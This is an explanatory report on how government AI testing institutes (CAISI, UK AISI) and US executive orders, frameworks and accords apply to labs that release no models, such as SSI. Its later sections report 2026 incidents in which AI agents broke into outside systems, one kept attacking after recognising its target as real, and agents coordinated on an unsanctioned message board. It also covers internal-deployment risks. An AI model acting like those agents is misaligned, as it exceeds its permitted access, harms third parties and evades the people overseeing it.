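# Government AI testing institutes and access to labs that release no models

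## What do government AI testing institutes do, and what is a lab that releases nothing?

A government AI testing institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models for security and safety risks. The two best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government. Both test frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, and both need the consent of the companies that build them. Most of those companies sell access to their models, so the institutes do much of their work in the weeks before a launch. A few well-funded labs work on advanced models, or say they do, but offer nothing to the public and so have no launch to prepare for. The most prominent is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. As of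 December 2026, it is unclear how a government would get to test what SSI builds.

### How a test works

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. The developer usually gives the institute's staff a private connection to the model. The staff send prompts and tasks through that connection, while the model stays on the developer's computers.

The staff test for particular dangerous abilities rather than general quality. At CAISI, these are mainly abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). Evaluators may give the model a long set of questions with known answers, for instance on laboratory procedure, or place it in a closed computer network and ask it to break into a machine there. They may also try prompts meant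 to get around its safeguards. They then compare the results with those of older models or human specialists, because a raw score means little by itself.

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, says in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that older methods check only the end result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight. An evaluator who doesn't read every step, he says, can miss a huge mistake along the way. The quality of a test therefore depends partly on how much of the model's working the evaluators can see.

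After testing, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix a weakness, add safeguards or delay the launch. Neither institute issues licences.

Testing before release is only part of the job. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported that CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that year also covered assessments after release and joint research. Some assessments need no agreement. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. DeepSeek publishes that model's files, so anyone can download and run it. Evaluators can also test a closed model sold over the internet by buying an account. But if a company keeps its model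 in-house, they can test it only with the company's permission.

### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

The Biden administration set up the American institute in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department said innovators would no longer be limited by "censorship and regulations", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Tom's Hardware nevertheless judged the centre's core function to be largely the same as before. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased systems.

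Its leadership was less steady. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, and pushed him out four days later. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

In May 2026, the press reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release because of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. On 2 June, President Trump signed a milder order, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) explain in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* that it creates a voluntary framework for government review of "covered frontier models", the order's category for models that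 pass a classified capability benchmark.

A second order, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties, according to the law firm note *What's In A Name?* by Arnold & Porter (2026). Because of the order, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for both names.

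On the day of that order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed a one-page White House accord. They promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. The accord is voluntary, and SSI did not sign it.

The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, followed on 4 October. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Trump told it to keep the United States ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. His list of tasks does not include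 testing models. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force to work with Clayton. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026), so it is not a testing body either.

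CAISI has moved closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, to work under Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA carried the story as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and it relies on one unnamed White House official. A month later two former officials told AP that the government had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that this could compromise the centre's independence.

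The centre is small. It receives $10 million a year, and AP calls it "tiny". It has no power to order a company to submit a model. In May it still lacked permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it had not passed. Congress had enacted no law broadly regulating AI by early October, according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In late November the centre's mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still referred to "voluntary agreements" with developers. Congress could make the centre permanent by law and still let each company decide whether to hand over a model.

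### UK AISI

The British institute began slightly earlier, as a small expert team that Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023 to build up knowledge of advanced models inside the state. The team, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, a few months before the US government renamed its own institute. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

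According to AP, CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. Britain therefore spends far more than the United States on examining frontier models, although it has far fewer frontier developers. The two institutes ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation in their early days, under their former names, and NIST lists a later joint exercise under their present ones.

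Despite its funding, the British institute has no legal power over developers. Ministers set it up without an Act of Parliament, and no statute obliges a company to give it a model, so its access can lapse. In mid-October 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #190* summed up one item of the week's policy news as "UK AISI regains access". This is only a headline, but it implies that the institute had lost access, which would be less likely if it had a legal right to demand models.

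### What a lab holds when it releases nothing

An institute would have something to test even if no launch were planned, because training produces usable models long before anyone sells them.

A modern AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. There are billions of them, and they determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. For a language model, training starts from more or less random weights. The software shows the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction of the next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone who has the resulting weights and enough hardware can run the model.

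Training can take months, so engineers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. A developer can load a checkpoint and question it much as it would a finished model, and an outsider can examine it too. An early checkpoint will be weaker than the finished model and may not yet have been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so testing it can understate some dangers and overstate others.

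Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight and token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company can estimate this figure before it starts, and an inspector could check it without ever talking to the model. It is a measure of effort, though, and only a rough guide to what the model can do.

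Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, for example to write code or do AI research. A model used this way may have access to the company's files and computers and may help build its successor, even if it has no customers. A no-release lab is a company that trains frontier models and offers none to anyone outside. It can have weights, checkpoints and heavy internal use, but it lacks the usual trigger (the event that starts a duty or an agreed right to test), which has mostly been an upcoming release.

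### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company's website declares "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as quoted in Akshita Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Business Standard, 2026). Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. Taken literally, SSI's plan is to release something eventually. SSI would skip the usual series of increasingly powerful products, so its first release would also be the most powerful system it knows how to build.

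SSI has raised billions of dollars on this plan while staying small. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, then $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and Nvidia later invested another $5 billion. These sums total $8 billion, the same figure Singh takes from The Economist, though the Israeli business paper Globes puts the total at $7 billion. Even the lower figure is 700 times CAISI's present annual allocation. SSI had just over 50 employees in August 2026, across Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

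Very little is known about what SSI has made. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI had published no research in two years, and that for a long time its website had only a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Calling it a no-release lab therefore assumes that it has trained a model at or near the frontier. Its funding makes this plausible, but no public test result shows it. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research, in which more data and computing power would still help but would be unlikely to repeat the leaps of the past decade. If he is right and SSI works accordingly, its most important model may not be its largest, so compute may also be a poor guide to what it has made.

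In August 2026 SSI seemed about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management is an investor in SSI, said on a podcast early that month that the company planned to release it in August. On 25 August Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z, another backer, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model, but 机器之心 and others connected the hint with SSI. On 26 August Globes reported that the launch was due by early the following week and passed on claims that people close to Sutskever were already trying the model.

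A news search on 4 December 2026 found no report that SSI had released a model. The search would probably have found a public launch of the sort Baker announced, but it could have missed a quiet handover to a few partners. If the model that Casado tried was SSI's, the company has let at least one investor see its work. SSI would then fit the strict definition of a no-release lab less well, though the public and testing institutes would still have nothing to examine.

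The August rumours also included a technical claim. According to Globes, SSI appeared to have found a way for a model to update its own weights while it reads, whereas existing models' weights stay fixed after training. Nobody has verified this. If it is true, evaluators' results would apply only to the version they tested, and the model would move away from that version as it kept learning. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant whom Globes interviewed, raised a related safety concern, that constant learning could change the model's nature in unexpected ways.

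SSI may eventually release something. Globes wrote in the same article that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. But even if it does, there will probably still be other labs that release nothing. The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", independent research laboratories founded over two years, with combined funding of $23 billion. Singh relays that fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial offering, so at least 19 had nothing on sale.

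Far fewer than 29 of these companies may be no-release labs, because a company can release work without selling anything. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations, and the count does not show how many train frontier models. Some have already started selling products, including Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which sells a platform called Tinker that customers use to adapt models to their own purposes. SSI is unusually well funded for the group. If The Economist's $23 billion total includes all of SSI's reported $8 billion, SSI received about a third of the money without having a product.

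## What event do the existing testing agreements attach to?

Most of the American arrangements for government testing set their timing by a model's launch date, and SSI has no confirmed launch date. There are five arrangements in all, each voluntary: CAISI's agreements of August 2024, its further agreements of May 2026, the executive order of 2 June 2026, the framework that officials wrote under that order, and the White House Accord of 29 September. A lab with no release plan could use only a few parts of them, mainly a clause in the June order that lets a developer ask the government to rate a model still in development.

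### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

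NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as allowing the government to evaluate models "before they are publicly available". Read literally, that phrase refers to a period rather than an event. A model that never becomes public stays in that period permanently, so an agreement in these terms would let CAISI test a no-release lab's model at any time.

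A launch gives both sides a date to work to. The developer wants the tests finished before the launch, and the evaluators know that the model they receive is close to the one people will use. CAISI and a lab that releases no models would have to agree on another occasion for testing, and NIST's description does not include one.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, a total that may include assessments after release. Some were of unreleased models, so CAISI can test a model that has no public version. This is a limited precedent for SSI, because the unreleased models may have been scheduled for release. NIST does not name the models, and all five companies sell or publish AI systems.

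The government gets much more access than a customer does. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do when nothing blocks its answers. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A no-release lab might find it easy to supply a model without safeguards, since it may never have added the ones a public product needs.

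NIST specifies no fixed length for the access and no penalty for a company that signs and later withholds a model. A bad result does not oblige a company to change anything, because the agreements are meant to support "voluntary product improvements". Each agreement covers only the company that signed it.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 set up a second route, which the security agencies mostly run. The order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", according to the text in the Federal Register, and so is narrower than CAISI's tests. The order would not cover a lab whose model was alarming in biology but ordinary at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The secretary of commerce,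 whose department includes CAISI, has only a consulting role, which the White House added between the May draft and the signed order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3(b) tells officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can do three things. Each depends on a different event.

A developer's own request triggers clause (i), which lets developers ask the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" are covered frontier models. The clause doesn't require a planned release, so a lab that releases no models could use it as it stands.

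The order imposes no duty on a lab whose model is found to be covered, so the lab could go on using the model internally as before. The government would learn that the model exists and presumably how it scored, since someone has to run the benchmark on it. The order doesn't specify who runs the benchmark, on whose computers, or how long the government may keep any access it needs. Officials would share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab might not see its full results.

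The phrase "under development" is also somewhat unclear. A company that sells models can treat development as ending roughly at launch. A no-release lab has no launch, and its most important model may have finished training months ago and now write the company's code every day. The order has no definition that settles whether that model still qualifies. But because the process is voluntary, a dispute would arise only if the lab asked for a rating and officials refused, which seems unlikely.

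Clause (ii) lets developers give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Some press accounts, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), shortened this to 30 days before public release. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, follows the wording more closely and counts back from the day other partners get access. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

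The choice of release date can shift the start of government access by weeks. Suppose a company plans to give its model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. Government access could begin on 1 April if it is counted 30 days back from the partners' date, but on 2 May if it is counted from the public launch. By then the banks and hospitals would already have had the model for a day.

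The window opens no earlier than 30 days before the planned date of release to partners. If a lab has no plan to release a model, the window never opens, however capable the model is. A longer window would not have changed this. The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, but both periods were also counted back from the planned release date.

The 30 days are a maximum for a company that does plan a launch, so it could offer the government three days and still comply with the order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the full period. That is sensible advice for OpenAI or Google, but it doesn't help a company that has no release timetable.

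Clause (iii) lets developers work with the government to select the trusted partners who will have early access, in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A lab that shares its model with nobody has no partners to select. It could take on partners without selling anything, for instance by giving a few electricity companies temporary access to the model so that they could find flaws in their own software. That access would have a start date, and the 30-day window could open before it. The lab would no longer be a no-release lab in the strict sense, but it would still have no public product.

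The August rumours about SSI raise a harder case. If the model that the investor Martin Casado tried was SSI's, someone outside the company had early access to it. The order does not define "trusted partners", so a broad reading would include any outsider, and giving Casado access would count as a release to a partner. A narrower reading fits the text better, because clause (iii) is about partners who help to secure infrastructure, and a venture capitalist trying out a model is not obviously doing that. SSI could lawfully have kept quiet on either reading.

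A lab that refuses faces no penalty under the order. Section 3(c) bars officials from treating the section as authority to require licenses, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing authority under other laws unchanged, so an official who wanted to compel a lab would have to rely on one of those laws.

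### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Officials finished designing the framework within the order's 60-day deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August they went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies that Forlini does not name. The White House chose not to publish the framework, and three sources told Axios that only companies in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

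The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Within two weeks the government released a first batch of 132 pages. Screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records, which total 60 pages.

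The White House withheld all 30 records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal itself. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September. They identify trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

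The government is withholding those 28 messages on the grounds that they would reveal confidential business information, because the trusted partners come from customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Choosing partners therefore seems to begin with a developer's customers, so a lab without any, like SSI, would have no list to send.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments done before wider release. The Center for AI Safety cites a Reuters report that companies can submit models for up to 30 days of review before deployment. If these accounts are right, the framework has the same gap as clause (ii) of the order. The seven pages may contain another trigger, but nobody outside the process can check.

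*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download. A week later, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include open models once they reached frontier level. Neither version of the plan would exclude a lab that keeps its weights private.

A leaked restriction on internal use would matter more to a no-release lab than to any other. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that the model under review sits in a secure environment and that the company's employees are limited in using it for the 30 days. A company preparing a launch loses some internal work on one model for a month and can then sell it. A no-release lab uses its model only internally, so it could lose most of the model's value for that month,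 with no later sales to make up for it. The account is second-hand, and "limited" could mean something mild, but if it is accurate, it gives such a lab a good reason not to take part.

The framework's secrecy is also an obstacle. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published on the morning of the meeting, pointed out that a company the White House had not briefed could face a complicated choice about opting in. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complains more broadly that only the big companies have read the rules. A small lab would have to make itself known to the White House to learn what it was volunteering for.

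Officials describe the framework as voluntary, and no penalty for refusing is publicly known. The Center for AI Safety warns that the government may enforce the framework as if it were mandatory, because the government has twice restricted Anthropic's advanced models on national security grounds. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Then in June the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini writes that this effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security.

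These cases show that an American developer can suffer for being on bad terms with the administration. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Forlini reports that Anthropic had refused a test, so the cases don't show what happens to a developer that declines one. Both measures also worked by cutting off sales. Losing defence contractors as customers is expensive for Anthropic, but a lab with no customers has no sales to lose. Export controls might still affect such a lab in other ways, particularly if it has an office abroad.

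### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The accord is the only one of the five whose wording starts with training. It calls for robust internal controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, during both training and deployment.

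"Training and deploying" could still exclude a lab that only trains, since on a strict reading a company must do both. But a lab that uses its model for its own coding and research has arguably deployed it, and many of the dangers that the accord lists do not depend on selling the model to customers. For example, the signatories promised that their models would not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts that this promise followed incidents in which models under test at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

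The accord gives the government no access, which is a problem for a testing institute. The findings of the internal checks and the outside audit go to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could perhaps choose CAISI as its outside evaluator, but it could also choose a private firm and never tell the government what the firm found.

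The accord's promises have no end date, and breaking them has no legal consequence, though Trump called the accord morally binding. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that kept the reference to training could apply to a lab years before the lab released anything, depending on how Congress dealt with the word "deploying".

### A lab with 60 staff and no release plan

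A hypothetical American lab with 60 employees has trained a model that writes most of the company's software and is unusually good at finding security flaws. The weights stay on the lab's own servers, nobody outside the lab has used the model, and management has no plan to release it.

None of the published terms sets a minimum number of staff, so the lab's small size doesn't exempt it. Its size does make participation a greater burden. If five engineers spent a month helping government evaluators, the work would occupy a twelfth of the lab's workforce for that month.

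Neither set of CAISI agreements applies, because the lab has signed nothing. It could ask CAISI for its own agreement, and the two could then test the latest checkpoint whenever they liked. Under the June order, the lab could also ask for a rating. If the NSA director decided that the model was covered, the government would know where a powerful hacking model is, but neither the lab nor the government would have to do anything more. The 30-day window could open only if the lab set a date for outside access. For example, if it decided to lend the model to one electricity company on 1 October, the window could open on 1 September.

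The lab would first have to ask to see the August framework's rules. It could adopt the accord's controls immediately, although an independent board committee and an outside auditor are a lot of oversight for 60 people.

| Instrument | What starts it | Does it start for this lab? | What the government would receive | Stated penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, August 2024 | Agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic, then usually a coming release | No | Nothing | None |
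| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Agreement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, then usually a coming release | No, but the lab could ask for its own | Under its own agreement, the model, perhaps without safeguards | None |
| June order: rating | The developer's request | Yes, if the lab asks | Knowledge that the model exists, and probably its cyber score | None |
| June order: early access | A planned release to other trusted partners | No | Nothing | None |
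| June order: choice of partners | A plan to give partners early access | No | Nothing | None |
| August framework | Unpublished; reportedly a coming release | Probably not | Unknown; reportedly up to 30 days of access if the lab takes part | None known |
| White House Accord | Training and deploying a frontier model | Arguably, if the lab signs | Nothing directly; findings go to the lab's board | None |

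Requesting a rating is the easiest step for this lab, because it needs no partner and no release date. But the lab would gain little by telling the security agencies that it has a model they might worry about, since it has no launch that their approval could make easier. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners under the June order against companies in conflict with the administration. A lab that shared his distrust would probably not volunteer even for the rating.

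### Whether SSI has signed any of them

SSI is not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) does not list it among the accord's six signatories. A news search found no report that SSI had made any such commitment, and no statement from the company that it had refused one. CAISI could have an unannounced agreement with SSI.

Companies do not sign the June order, and nobody has published whether SSI has asked for a rating under it. The August framework is the least certain of the five because the government has not disclosed which companies take part. SSI could have been among the smaller companies at the briefing on 4 August.

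Nvidia, which signed the accord, is an investor in SSI. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia also gave SSI access to its latest AI computing hardware in July 2026. But the signatories made their promises for "each of our companies", so Nvidia's signature does not commit SSI to anything, even for models SSI trains on Nvidia's machines.

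## Why would a government test a model that is never released?

An unreleased model can do harm while it is still inside the company that trained it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during internal tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Thieves could also steal a model's weights, or the company could secretly use the model to build much stronger ones. The damage reported so far has been small, though, and a lab like SSI has some good reasons to keep testers out.

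### How a model can do harm without customers

Most product testing protects the buyer. Testing a car or toy before the sale is early enough, because an unsold one endangers almost nobody. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that advanced AI is different. It compares AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

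One danger is theft. The risks from public release or internal use end when the company withdraws the product or stops using the model, but the risk of theft, as METR points out, lasts as long as the company keeps the weights. A government could learn from a test how much a theft would matter and therefore how much protection the weights need, though the test would not make them harder to steal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries of their 2026 incidents mention no stolen weights, so those incidents are not evidence for this danger.

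Internal use is a slower and less visible danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A company may gain more from using a model that can do the work of AI researchers than from selling it, and withholding the model also keeps it from competitors. The report gives SSI as an example, because its stated mission makes it very likely to keep every model before superintelligence inside the company.

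They calculate how quickly such a company could move. If better software normally lets developers reach the same performance with a third of the compute each year, efficiency grows by a factor of 3ᵗ over t years. If an internal model raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9, the company makes a normal year's progress when 9ᵗ = 3, which gives t = ½, or six months. The 9 is an assumption. But because the gain comes from software, outsiders would see no new data centre or jump in electricity use to warn them.

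In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that said some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The employees are well placed to know, but this is still their opinion. Governments have little means of checking it, since current rules tie most duties to external release, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

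Internal use also gives a few people a powerful tool that nobody outside the company can see. Staff may have versions that comply with every request, including harmful ones. METR and Apollo both worry that employees could misuse the tool, and Apollo's most extreme scenario is a coup by a small group of executives and researchers. Stix and colleagues said in 2025 that they had no public evidence on how well companies guard their internal models, which made much of their account informed speculation.

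The model could also use its access to the company's systems to pursue a goal that nobody at the company intended. METR warns that this can happen even during training, so a test just before release would come too late to prevent it.

A lab that had released nothing for years could also launch something far stronger than the public had seen. Step-by-step releases give people time to adapt. METR gives the example of AI-generated photographs, which may fool people who don't know that AI can make realistic ones and so haven't learned to distrust them. If SSI kept to its original plan, outsiders would have no weaker versions to learn from. An early government test would provide some warning, at least to officials.

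No lab made such a leap in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI instead announced in August, before releasing its Astra model, that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI also paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security standards, so it was treating internal use itself as a risk. But outsiders learned of the danger only because the company chose to tell them.

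### Three sets of incidents in 2026

The largest incident was the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over several days from 11 July, OpenAI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

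Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that AI agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

OpenAI had not released the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and never intended to. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. By then OpenAI had missed several warning signs over a period of weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

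Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The incidents went back to April. In the most serious case, the model reached several hundred rows of live data, and another incident affected 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

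The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal research model. Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on general release at the time. Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after its written reasoning had identified the target as real, whereas the internal research model stopped. The only model known to be unreleased therefore behaved best, though Anthropic cautions against concluding much from so few cases. Anthropic had told all three models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

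In the third case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual patient records, and OpenAI had known of the access since August, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

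The model was probably unreleased. The access happened during training, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls it a "research model", but neither account names it.

### The case for leaving such a lab alone

A lab with no users cannot supply its model to fraudsters, hackers or terrorists. Much of the usual testing is meant to prevent misuse by such people, and METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many of the harms they might cause. An institute could therefore reasonably decide to spend its time on models that millions of people are about to use.

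The modest damage in 2026 strengthens this argument. As far as anyone has found, the Medicare agent exposed nobody's medical records. For comparison, Cyprus Mail lists several ordinary Australian data breaches, including one in 2022 that exposed the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers of the insurer Medibank.

Still, none of these incidents depended on customers. The developers' own models caused the harm, so a lab with no users avoids the risks that come from users but not the risk of incidents like these. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. A lab that releases no models may lack such safeguards, so an institute would learn more there from studying how agents behave and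 how well the lab contains them than from testing whether the model refuses bad requests.

Secrecy also has benefits. Thieves are less likely to try to steal a model they have never heard of, and competitors cannot easily copy a method that nobody has described. METR concedes that hiding a model gives it some protection.

The protection may not last long. According to the Center for AI Safety, UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. That gap is between publicly known models, so a wholly secret lab might keep its lead for longer. But agents can also break secrecy, as when GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset during the Hugging Face incident.

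Secrecy also keeps victims uninformed, as it did the Australian government for 84 days. A confidential government test would keep most of the benefit of secrecy while ensuring that someone outside the company knew about the model.

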